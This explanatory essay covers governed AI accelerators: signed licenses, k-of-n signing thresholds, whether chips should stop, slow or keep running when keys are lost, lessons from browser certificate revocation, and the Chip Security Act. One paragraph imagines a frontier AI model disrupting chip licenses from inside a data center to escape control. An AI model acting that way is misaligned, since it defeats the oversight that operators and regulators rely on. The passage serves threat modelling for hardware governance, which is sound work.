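# What governed AI chips should do when the keys that authorize them are unavailable

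## How a governed chip comes to depend on someone's signature

A governed chip is an AI accelerator (a processor that trains and runs large AI models) that either checks for outside authorization before it works or can prove facts about how its owner uses it. Researchers have proposed such chips because computing power seems easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Ansari (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms: large training runs need facilities that draw a great deal of power, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and the number of operations a chip performs can be measured.

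In the stricter designs, the authorization is a license, a signed message that allows a chip to run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When the license runs out, the owner needs a new one. A regulator can therefore disable stolen or smuggled chips, or halt a whole line of AI development in an emergency, by withholding new licenses. But licenses may also fail to arrive because the regulator has lost its key, or because the states that must sign together are in a dispute. Chips whose owners have broken no rule must then keep running, run in a reduced mode, or stop.

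*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains why designers build chips that stop by default instead of relying on a command to stop. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a "stop" signal, so the only dependable remote off-switch is a "go" signal that somebody can withhold. Engineers call this a dead-man default, an action that happens automatically when an expected signal stops arriving, whatever the cause.

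### Signatures and thresholds

Public-key cryptography gives a signer two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which can be shared freely and stored in a chip. To sign a message, the signer's equipment reduces it to a short fingerprint, or hash, that changes if the message is altered. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature matches a message, but making a new signature requires the private key. *Governable AI* (2025) applies this method to rules for AI systems and keeps the private key in a USB device with its own cryptographic chip. The signed rules can travel over an insecure channel because the receiving device will detect tampering. A rightful signer who loses the private key can no longer produce valid signatures, even with every chip, every old license and the complete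 blueprints.

A k-of-n threshold divides signing power among n signers and requires signatures from any k of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out the check as a short program. The device hashes the proposed firmware and checks the accompanying signatures against the public keys of its authorized signers, counting each signer at most once. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. Raising k makes abuse harder but also makes it easier for missing signers to block updates. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief must steal three keys, and updates can continue after the loss of two signers but not three. In general, n − k + 1 absent or unwilling signers are enough to block an update, so one is enough if the rule requires unanimity. The threshold can differ by type of decision, with a supermajority for new firmware and fewer signatures for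 a changed parameter. An update can also change the list of signers, so a group that still has k signers can replace lost members before too few remain to approve the change.

### Offline licensing in firmware

In January 2024, RAND, a US research organization, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, each published a report proposing licenses for AI chips. The CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, outlined a security module that would block a chip lacking valid firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) or, where one applies, an up-to-date operating license. Neither report went into much detail. Petrie (2024) examined the details in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* and looked for the simplest version of licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

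The license in this design is a small file, signed by the regulator, that lists how many clock cycles the chip may run, which chip the license is for, and the license's own ID number. A clock cycle is one tick of the processor's internal timer. The paper's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or just under six days of running at two billion cycles a second, which is roughly the speed of a current data center chip.

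When the chip powers up, it first performs secure boot, a check that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then looks in its permanent memory for a license that passes four tests:

1. The device ID in the license matches the chip's own.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number (a negative one, for instance, fails).
4. The signature fits the contents of the license and the regulator's public key, a copy of which sits inside the firmware.

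If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and performs no computation until it has a valid license. If a license passes, the chip records the ID so that nobody can use the same license twice, adds the allowance to a meter, and works normally. The meter falls as the clock ticks, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Several small design choices in this scheme determine how long a chip could keep running without a regulator. The chip can store more than one license, so an owner can build up a reserve. Petrie lists such stockpiling among the attacks on the system, since it would let an owner carry on after regulators had ordered a halt, and suggests that regulators demand proof of use before they issue more licenses. But an honest owner would have only that reserve to rely on if the regulator's key went missing, and the proof-of-use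 rule would shrink it. The unused part of a license is also lost when the chip loses power, because preserving it would take a kind of secure rewritable memory that the design does not assume. An owner waiting for the key to be restored therefore has good reason to keep every chip switched on.

Memory also limits how many licenses a chip can use. The safest place to record used licenses is in eFuses, tiny switches that a chip can set once and never reset, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Issuing fewer, larger licenses would help, and would also let the chip run longer before it needs a new one. A chip with no suitable memory can generate a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign a reply to it. Nobody can store that reply in advance, so the regulator must be available and willing to sign at every restart. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for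 AI Compute*, later built this approach into the circuitry itself.

A license that counts cycles runs down only while the chip is working, so an idle chip keeps its allowance as long as the power stays on. A license that expires by date runs down whether or not the chip is used. If the signer disappeared, a fleet on cycle-counted licenses would stop gradually, starting with the busiest chips, while a fleet whose dated licenses had all begun on the same morning would stop all at once.

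### Which key is missing

Besides licenses, some designs give a governed chip a ruleset, which is a set of signed firmware rules that specify which computations the chip may perform. The owner must install a new ruleset periodically, and an onboard clock tracks the time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests an interval of three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which works out how a group of states might run such a system, suggests perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that bugs do not persist, and longer once the firmware is stable. The group may also sign a lifetime extension, which prolongs the current ruleset without changing it and usually needs fewer signers than a new ruleset.

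A governed chip also depends on signatures to prove where it is and what state it is in. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed response. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Attestation is a signed report by the chip about itself, such as which firmware it runs. The chip signs the report with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps the matching public key so that others can check it.

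The table sets out what follows when each of these is missing and everything else still works.

| What is missing | Stops at once | Stops later | Never stops for this reason alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| License key (regulator) | Issue of new licenses | Each chip, when its current and stored licenses run out, or at a restart if it has none in store | Validity of licenses already issued |
| Ruleset keys (the k-of-n group) | New rules and repairs to old ones | Some or all computation, if the ruleset has an expiry date and nobody can extend it | A chip whose ruleset has no expiry date |
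| Firmware key (manufacturer) | New firmware, including security fixes | Nothing, unless a license or rule demands a newer version than the chip has | Starting up with firmware the manufacturer has already signed |
| Location servers | Fresh proof of where the chip is | Full operation, if the rules tie it to a recent location check | Computation, where location checks only inform the regulator |
| Attestation keys or records | Reports that outsiders can verify | Supply of new licenses, if the regulator wants such reports first | Computation under a license already in hand |

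Losing the firmware key does not by itself stop the chips from working, and an owner might not notice for months. But in Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the manufacturer's signature protects that firmware from alteration. Whoever holds the firmware key can therefore give the chips a different regulator or remove the license requirement. If the regulator loses its license key, the manufacturer can sign an update containing a new public key, as long as it still has the firmware key and chip owners can install the update.

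Petrie and colleagues point out that if chips enter a restricted mode when they cannot confirm their position, the operator of the location servers can shut down a particular chip by ignoring its requests. They suggest concealing which chip a request comes from, or letting chips trust the servers of several states. An outsider could cause the same failure without any key. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that attackers could flood the servers with traffic until they stop responding, and recommend having many servers. For attestation, a simpler precaution is to keep a local copy of the manufacturer's list of public keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already supports this for data centers with no outside connection.

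### Why the signature does not arrive

The most permanent cause of unavailability is the loss or destruction of keys. If too few private keys remain to meet the signing threshold and no backup exists, the remaining signers cannot produce a valid license, even if they all agree to.

In a deadlock, all the keys are intact, but so many signers refuse or disagree that the threshold isn't met. A deadlock can end in an afternoon if the signers reach agreement, or it can last for years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats deadlock as a serious danger for rulesets that expire, because failing to agree on the next ruleset would lock down every device in the system. Its main remedy is the lifetime extension.

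A signing body may also dissolve, for example because a legislature abolishes the agency, a treaty lapses, or a manufacturer goes bankrupt. The hardware that holds the key may then be undamaged while nobody has the legal authority, or the passwords, to use it. Whether the loss is permanent depends on whether a successor inherits the key, which is more a legal question than a cryptographic one.

A cut communication channel is usually the mildest case, since the signers are willing and the license may already exist. Licenses can travel by any route, and the owner of a chip with no network connection can, in Petrie's account, send its device ID to the regulator by email. A courier with a storage drive would do. The later off-switch paper draws the same line, treating the destruction of all keys as permanent disablement and a network failure as something to bridge with licenses that last for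 days. (Theft of a key is the reverse problem, because a thief can produce too many licenses.)

These causes can also compound. If one member of a 3-of-5 group loses its key and another ceases to exist, the remaining three must all sign, so each gains an unintended veto.

All four look identical from inside the chip, because in each case the meter is at zero and there is no valid license in memory. A designer might want the chip to stop when a regulator has deliberately refused a license but keep running when a cable has broken. The chip cannot distinguish these cases on its own, and its owner could break a cable on purpose. Any leniency that depends on the cause therefore needs evidence the owner cannot fake, such as another signed message, which someone would have to sign.

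### Stop, continue or fall back

When a chip's authorization has run out and the owner cannot renew it, a fail-closed chip stops, while a fail-open chip keeps running at full capacity. A chip in reduced mode keeps running, but either at lower speed or under a baseline ruleset, which is a permanent and more restrictive set of permitted computations.

The term "fail-safe" is best avoided here because it doesn't specify who should be kept safe. Makers of electric door locks call a lock fail-safe if it opens when the power goes out, so that people can escape a burning building, and fail-secure if it stays locked. A hospital whose diagnostic software runs on governed chips would want them to stay usable without authorization, as a fail-safe door does without power. A regulator who withheld licenses because a training run looked dangerous would want the chips to stop. Keeping the owner safe can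 conflict with keeping the public safe, although the public also includes the hospital's patients.

Published licensing designs tend to stop the chip, though some allow it to run more slowly. Petrie's chip halts outright. O'Gara and colleagues would have a chip with an expired license either shut down or work at reduced capacity, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, allows for shutdown or a severe slowdown. The RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, drops the chip to 1% of its performance. A chip at that speed may still save its data and report its condition, but it is effectively useless for training or serving large models. None of these designs fails open, because an owner who disliked the license terms could then escape them by unplugging the network. Failing open suits schemes in which the chip only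 reports, and a missing report leads to questions or an inspection instead of a halt.

### What exists in late 2026

No government appears to require AI chips to have a renewable cryptographic license before they run, but many of the parts of such a system exist. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, has secure boot, attestation and protection against a return to older firmware. Intel has sold licenses that unlock functions of its processors under the name Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a commercial precedent. A processor without one of these licenses still runs, but without the functions the license would unlock.

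Location checks are the most developed. Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location from its communication with Nvidia's servers, beginning with the Blackwell generation, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software is part of a system for monitoring fleets of chips, which TechSpot reports Nvidia has since rolled out, with an agent on the customer's premises that sends data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia describes the service as optional and says it is not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. If Nvidia's servers went offline, operators would lose a dashboard and some evidence of location, but their chips would keep computing. The Chip Security Act also concerns chip location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker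 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it in mid-November among bills that might be added to the US defense authorization act.

Estimates differ on how soon licensing could be ready. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept for chips people already own might take three months, and a sturdier version six. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says licensing will need future generations of hardware and probably a legal mandate. The two estimates concern different standards of security. A firmware lock would stop a casual smuggler but, as Petrie concedes, remains open to physical attack, and hardware that could withstand a determined state would take longer to develop. CNAS estimated that the development work would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips with the new features would be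 in use.

Shared control is the least developed part. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, but rates schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can begin as speculative, with no prototype. One open question is how these schemes should handle a signatory who does not respond.

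## The case for stopping when authorization runs out

The case for stopping begins with the fact that a chip's owner can block a command to stop but cannot forge a license to continue. In a 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie considers the worst case, in which the chips are shielded, offline and in unknown places, so no "off" signal can reliably reach them.

A regulator who relies on expiring licenses can stop a chip by not renewing its license, without having to find the chip or know who has it.

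Withholding a license works only if the chip fails closed. If it fails open, it keeps running without a license, and the regulator has to send a refusal, which the owner can block. Anyone who accepts that owners control what reaches their chips should find this argument hard to reject. People can still dispute how many owners would want to block a refusal, and how much of a burden the rest should bear to guard against those few.

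Fines can also deter owners from unplugging chips, but only owners a court can reach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that someone who smuggles chips abroad can decline to prove how they use them, and that a state might let some of its chips "go missing" into a secret data center and deny all knowledge. Chips that enforce the rules themselves would still block forbidden work in both cases, which also makes it less important to track who owns each one. A fail-open chip would lose that advantage in these cases, because smugglers would routinely cut it off from the regulator.

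### Petrie's embedded off-switch

The firmware scheme that Petrie proposed in 2024 checks licenses in one place, so an attacker with physical access has a single mechanism to defeat. The 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data from one part of the chip to another. It works like this:

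1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, or nonce, and the chip sends it out to whoever authorizes its use, probably by way of the owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to the allowance.
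5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a license twice, because an old license answers an old number. For a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one at about 10<sup>-25</sup>. (Those inputs actually give a figure ten times smaller, but the risk is negligible either way.)

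Starting with no allowance after a power loss defends against theft. A chip that someone pulls out of a rack loses whatever allowance it had left before it can be installed elsewhere. A power cut at an honest data center has the same effect. Petrie also sketches a block that builds its nonces from an ID number and a counter, to avoid relying on random number generators, whose quality is hard to verify. This design would use up about 2,000 bits of write-once memory over five years of daily licenses. Because the counter is predictable, a signer could also prepare replies before an expected absence.

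The blocks take up little room. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and the random number generator adds as few as 70. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie expects it to be harder to fit the blocks into the chip's physical layout and to persuade the leading chip designers to include them.

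Petrie argues that the blocks reverse the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once. An attacker must get past thousands of separate circuits without damaging the logic beside them, since a fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation, and must then start again on the next chip. The design is meant to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. Resisting a state is a more ambitious goal. Ansari agrees that redundancy is the design's strength but sees a weakness in spreading the blocks across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Nobody has built a working prototype, so both judgments rest on analysis of a design on paper.

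Redundancy also creates risks for honest owners. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could disable a chip with a valid license, but expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control that risk. Petrie does not mention a second risk, which comes from the recommendation to put several kinds of block in each chip, based on different kinds of cryptography, so that a break in one algorithm does not unlock the chip. Each kind needs its own secret on the authorizer's side, so each one added gives the signers another secret to lose. If a chip has three kinds of block and all must receive licenses, losing any one of the three secrets is enough to stop it.

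### Destroyed keys and cut networks

Destroying every license key would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups at several distant sites, strictly controlling who can enter those sites, and using certified hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and sign with them. Petrie describes the destruction of keys as an attack, but backups protect equally well against a fire or a technician's mistake. They are less useful if the organization responsible for signing has dissolved.

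More backups also give a thief more places to try. Petrie would counter theft by requiring several signers and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who obtains one key can unlock only part of the fleet. Separate keys would also limit the damage from accidents. With ten equal batches and ten keys, losing one key would strand a tenth of the chips. But signers with ten keys are more likely to lose at least one, so partial loss would become more common. Total loss would become rarer only if the signers stored the keys in separate places, since one flood could otherwise destroy them all.

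If the network is cut, licenses that last for days leave time to restore it, and Petrie suggests satellite links or couriers as emergency routes. Petrie puts the outgoing nonces at about 10 kilobytes. If that is the figure for each chip, requests from 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. The owner's security rules may be a greater obstacle than the amount of data, because an owner who deliberately keeps a data center disconnected from outside networks may object to sending out any data at all.

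These measures make it less likely that the signers will become unavailable, or help the chip last through an outage. None of them unlocks a chip after its signers have gone. Whatever makes the keys unavailable, a defender of fail-closed chips can spend as much as necessary on keeping the signers able to sign, but cannot let the chip treat a missing signature as permission to run.

### The incentive to silence the signers

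The default also affects how often signers stop issuing authorizations. If chips unlock when authorizations stop, anyone who wants unsupervised computing power has a reason to flood the signers' servers, destroy their keys, or bribe or threaten the people who hold them. An owner could unlock a few chips by disconnecting them from the network, but an attack on the signers would unlock every chip at once, and it would be hard to tell which of the many owners who benefited had arranged it.

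Signers might have the same temptation. If the chips fail open under a 4-of-5 rule, two states that regret a treaty can release every chip it covers by no longer signing, without stealing a key or formally withdrawing. If the chips fail closed, those two states would stop their own chips along with everyone else's. Petrie and colleagues say one advantage of jointly signed rulesets is that even the most powerful states could not easily abandon an agreement on their own. Failing closed preserves this advantage for a while, whereas failing open would give up much of it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a state that can manufacture chips could gradually leave the agreement by making ungoverned ones.

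The adversary might be a frontier AI model already running on the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes earlier proposals for overlooking this threat and concentrating on people who should not have the chips. A model trying to escape control could benefit from interrupting the licenses of fail-open chips, and it might be well placed to do so from inside the data center. On fail-closed chips, the same interference would eventually shut down the hardware the model was running on.

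Failing closed makes the signers a target for anyone who wants to stop other people's chips, such as a rival state or a criminal demanding a ransom. But when chips stop, their owners notice within days and have every reason to report the problem and help repair it. If an attack unlocks chips instead, the owners who benefit have no reason to tell anyone, and the regulator may not learn for months what they did with the chips.

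### What browsers did when no answer came

The web is the closest thing we have to a large trial of these defaults. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to that site. Certificates expire, but for years most lasted a year or more. If someone steals a site's private key before then, the authority can revoke the certificate, but the browser has to find out. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser check by querying the authority's server. When the server doesn't answer, a browser that accepts the certificate anyway soft-fails, or fails open, and one that rejects it hard-fails, or fails closed.

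Browsers soft-failed for sensible reasons. Wi-Fi login pages in hotels and airports often block all other traffic, including the revocation check, so a browser that hard-failed could not have got past them. Authorities' servers also sometimes went down. Commercial pressure also played a part. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* reports a fear that users would desert the first browser to hard-fail.

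Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explained the flaw in this in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). To exploit a stolen key, an attacker must intercept the victim's connection to the website, and can then usually block the revocation check too. The browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because they may work 99% of the time, but not when they are needed. The checks also delayed browsing by a median of about 300 milliseconds. Google therefore planned to drop them from Chrome and instead send browsers a list of important revocations through its update system. To keep a revocation from reaching a browser, an attacker would have to block those updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack.

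Langley did not recommend hard-fail checks. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) warns that if every browser required an answer, an attacker could take down many websites by taking down one authority's OCSP servers. Attackers would then concentrate on those servers, and the authorities might not be able to afford to defend them. Saboteurs would have the same incentive to attack the servers behind any fail-closed chip that needs an answer every few minutes, which counts against such designs.

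Langley's preferred solution, described in a post from ImperialViolet (2011), was to make certificates valid for only a few days, fetch new ones automatically, and revoke a certificate by not renewing it. A six-hour outage at an authority would then be harmless, and only an outage of several days would cause trouble.

In *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues built a prototype whose certificates lasted four days. The web server was to fetch a new one every day, so a failed attempt left a few days to fix the problem. Browsers needed no changes because they already rejected expired certificates by default. To cause outages, an attacker would have to keep the certificate authority offline for several days. The authority could also sign certificates in batches, keep its private key offline, and leave distribution to companies that specialize in withstanding floods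 of traffic, but anyone who broke in could take the whole batch. Petrie's random nonces rule out signing in advance, so a chip licensing authority would have to keep its signing equipment in regular use, which would leave it more exposed.

A web certificate that expires after four days unless someone renews it is much like a chip license. Web engineers came to this design for a similar reason, after finding that an attacker could block the message meant to revoke a certificate.

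The web has been slow to adopt it, and some of the reasons don't support the argument. Let's Encrypt, the authority that issues the most certificates, turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because every check told the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and also cites the cost and complexity of running the service. Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates, so its decision was not a judgment about soft-fail. Google's certificate authority planned to drop OCSP by May 2026 (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

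The six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt made generally available in January 2026 are better evidence. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, justifies them partly on the grounds that revocation is unreliable, which can leave users exposed for as long as 90 days after a key is stolen. But website operators have to ask for them, and *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* reports that the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will lower its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of a 47-day industry limit that takes effect in March 2029.

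Even a 45-day certificate lifetime may be too long to help much. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) observes that attackers now need only minutes, which makes 45 days little better than 90. Expiry doesn't have to be as fast for chip licenses to interrupt the training of a large model, which takes weeks or months. A license that runs out after a few days could still do that, but it would do little against someone who needed the chips for an afternoon.

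### Where the comparison with the web fails

Soft-fail is weaker on a governed chip than in a browser because the person to guard against may be the chip's owner. In a browser, the revocation check protects the user, who wants it to work, and the attacker is somewhere on the network and may be able to interfere only briefly. A chip's owner controls the building, the power and every cable for as long as the chip lasts. Chrome's alternative of pushing out a list of revocations wouldn't work either, because the owner can block the list indefinitely. ImperialViolet mentions one case where soft-fail does help, which is checking the signature on a program that arrives by email, since the sender usually can't intercept the recipient's revocation check. That exception doesn't extend to governed chips, because the owner can intercept the chip's check.

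Other differences weaken the case for failing closed. When a certificate expires, the website keeps running, and the browser shows a warning that some users click past. The website's operator can also get a certificate from another authority, since browsers typically trust hundreds of them. A chip owner whose only regulator has stopped responding has no other issuer to use. Experience with the web suggests that people will tolerate strict expiry when they can choose among many issuers, but it is much weaker evidence that they would tolerate it with only one.

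A licensing scheme could have several issuers too. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which a license from any one of a set of governments is enough. The chips would then stop only if all of those governments stopped issuing licenses, which makes an accidental shutdown far less likely. It also weakens control, because a single friendly government could keep an owner's chips running against the wishes of all the others. Requiring every government to sign gives the strongest control but lets the failure of any one of them stop the chips. A scheme whose chips fail closed still has to set how many governments must sign, and how much the default harms lawful owners depends heavily on that number.

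### Why lawful owners should bear the risk

The obvious objection to stopping is that it harms lawful owners when the signers make mistakes. A company that has followed every rule, along with its customers, could lose computing power because an agency mislaid a key. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* similarly criticizes kill switches in general, because not every threat calls for a complete halt and shutting down a whole chip disrupts harmless work that shares the system.

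Most failures need not affect the owner. If licenses last for days and owners renew them early, as Topalovic and colleagues proposed for certificates, a server fault that lasts an afternoon won't stop the chips. Lawful owners are at risk only when an outage outlasts the license or coincides with a restart.

For longer outages, the case for stopping depends on comparing the losses it causes with the losses it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a million governed chips, each earning its owner $50 a day, and that once a decade the signers remain unavailable for ten days after the licenses expire. Each stoppage costs owners $500 million, or $50 million a year on average. If the disaster that the licenses guard against would cost $1 trillion, stopping is worth the cost as long as it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 20,000. Someone who thinks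 AI might cause a catastrophe will readily accept that trade, but someone who thinks the danger is remote, or who expects a determined adversary to obtain ungoverned chips anyway, will not. No reliable estimate exists for the reduction in risk, and the $50 million leaves out harm to people who depend on the chips, such as hospital patients.

Losing the keys permanently would be worse than a temporary outage because owners would lose the chips themselves as well as the income from them. If one set of keys served the whole country, every owner would lose their chips at once, and insurers could not easily spread that risk. Petrie's design fixes the public key in the silicon, so there would be no simple way to recover. Supporters of fail-closed chips therefore need to show that permanent loss can be made extremely rare, though they can tolerate temporary outages more readily.

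Some owners might get access to chips in return for accepting the risk of a stoppage. Petrie suggested in the 2024 paper that licensing might allow manufacturers to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. An exporting government would have little reason to approve such a sale if the customer could remove the restriction by disconnecting the chip. A domestic company that could have bought the same chip without a license requirement would not get this benefit. The fairest remedy for that company may be a law requiring the regulator to pay for any stoppage the owner did not cause. The public would then bear more of the cost of a precaution meant to protect it, and the regulator would have a financial reason to look after its keys.

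## The case for letting chips run and reporting the failure

A chip that fails open keeps running when a signature is missing, so its owner loses nothing, though the regulator loses some information. The case for this default rests on a missing signature being weak evidence of smuggling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a million lawfully held chips, and that one in a thousand fails a check on a given day because of a loose cable, a bad update or a server fault. Smugglers hold another 100 chips, all of which fail. Only 9% of the 1,100 failures involve smuggled chips, so stopping every chip that failed would stop ten lawful chips for each smuggled one. If the regulator waits a week and lawful owners repair 95% of the faults in that time, 150 failures remain, two-thirds of which involve smuggled chips.

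A fail-closed scheme can filter out honest faults in the same way, by issuing licenses that outlast a week's outage. Once the week is over, though, a fail-closed chip stops, even if the regulator caused the fault. Under a reporting scheme, a person investigates, and a mistake leads to some phone calls and perhaps an inspection. If the signers have lost their keys permanently, the fail-open chip keeps working until it wears out.

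### Nvidia's objections to kill switches

The best-known public case against chips that someone else can stop is Nvidia's August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable chips remotely is a single point of failure, because one flaw or stolen secret could bring down every system that contains it. Nvidia's processors run in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and television broadcasting as well as AI data centers. The company calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and predicts that they would fracture trust in American technology.

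Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a store of keys that would let it decrypt Clipper communications. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it. The comparison is imperfect, since Clipper was designed to let officials read private messages and a license gives nobody access to an owner's data. But both depend on a central store of secrets, and losing license keys is more dangerous in one respect. People could still have made calls if the government had lost its Clipper keys, but governed chips could stop working if nobody could issue their licenses.

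Parts of Nvidia's argument do not apply to the published licensing designs. The post objects to switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but a licensing law would be public and buyers would know the terms. AI rules would also not cover many of the machines it lists, such as casino machines and game consoles. Threshold signing and backup keys make a single point of failure less likely, but they do not limit how much stops if the failure happens anyway, so that part of the objection holds. If an attacker destroyed the keys of a fail-open scheme, the regulator would be unable to monitor chips for a while, which is serious, but the scanners and the data centers would keep running.

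Nvidia has a financial interest here, since it would bear much of the cost of any restriction on sales. But it is also well placed to know what its customers will refuse to buy, and the best evidence on that comes from China.

### Beijing's questions about backdoors

On July 31, 2025, a few days before Nvidia published its post, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet US export rules for sale to Chinese customers. The regulator asked for supporting documents and cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking technology in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

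The episode shows that a buyer's government may act on suspicion alone, before any law requires a control and even when the manufacturer denies that one exists. It's weaker evidence of what buyers want, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and so had a reason to cast doubt on the H20 whatever it believed. The episode also doesn't clearly favor failing open, because the regulator cited lawmakers' calls for tracking, which a fail-open chip might still allow.

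A year later, Beijing denounced a move to add three export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the US defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By then the Act's proposed text had a clause about kill switches, which evidently did not end Beijing's objections, although the other two measures would have angered Beijing on their own.

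The choice of default could plausibly sway only buyers in countries friendlier to the United States. A hospital group in Brazil or a bank in Malaysia might accept a chip that reports its location but refuse one that stops when an office in Washington closes. If such a buyer chose an ungoverned chip from another supplier, the regulator would have no control over that chip and get no reports from it. A weaker mechanism on most of the world's chips could therefore be worth more than a strict one on half of them. Nobody seems to have measured how many buyers would switch suppliers, so this part of the case rests on judgment.

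### What the Chip Security Act would do about a failed check

The Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips, does not directly address lost signing keys because it requires no operating license. It does address the related problem of what should happen when a chip fails a required check, and the prescribed response has become milder over time.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the original *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. Export license holders would have had to promptly report any credible information that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with. The bill had no clause on kill switches, but it ordered a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illicitly. If Commerce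 judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years, and they could have included one that disabled stolen chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions, which extend the deadline from 180 days to one year and make location verification one of about four methods Commerce could choose from, along with periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that an owner who expects an audit can move incriminating chips before the auditors arrive, and argues that inspections should be random, as they are for nuclear sites. This objection matters a good deal for a reporting scheme, which has no other safeguard if its checks are easy to fool.

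In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require Commerce to study the available mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days, then issue a final rule within a year. The rule "may" require a report to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination; the 2025 version made that report mandatory. The rule must also allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due.

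Under this version, a chip keeps running if the servers that check its location go down. Commerce would set a deadline for the owner to get the check working again. If the owner misses it, and if Commerce has chosen to require reports, the bureau learns of the failure and can verify the chip's location in some other way. The owner may also be able to avoid the servers altogether, because the amendment accepts on-site audits and periodic statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. A data center with no outside connection could comply by these means, and losing a key would be only an inconvenience where inspections can replace the cryptographic check.

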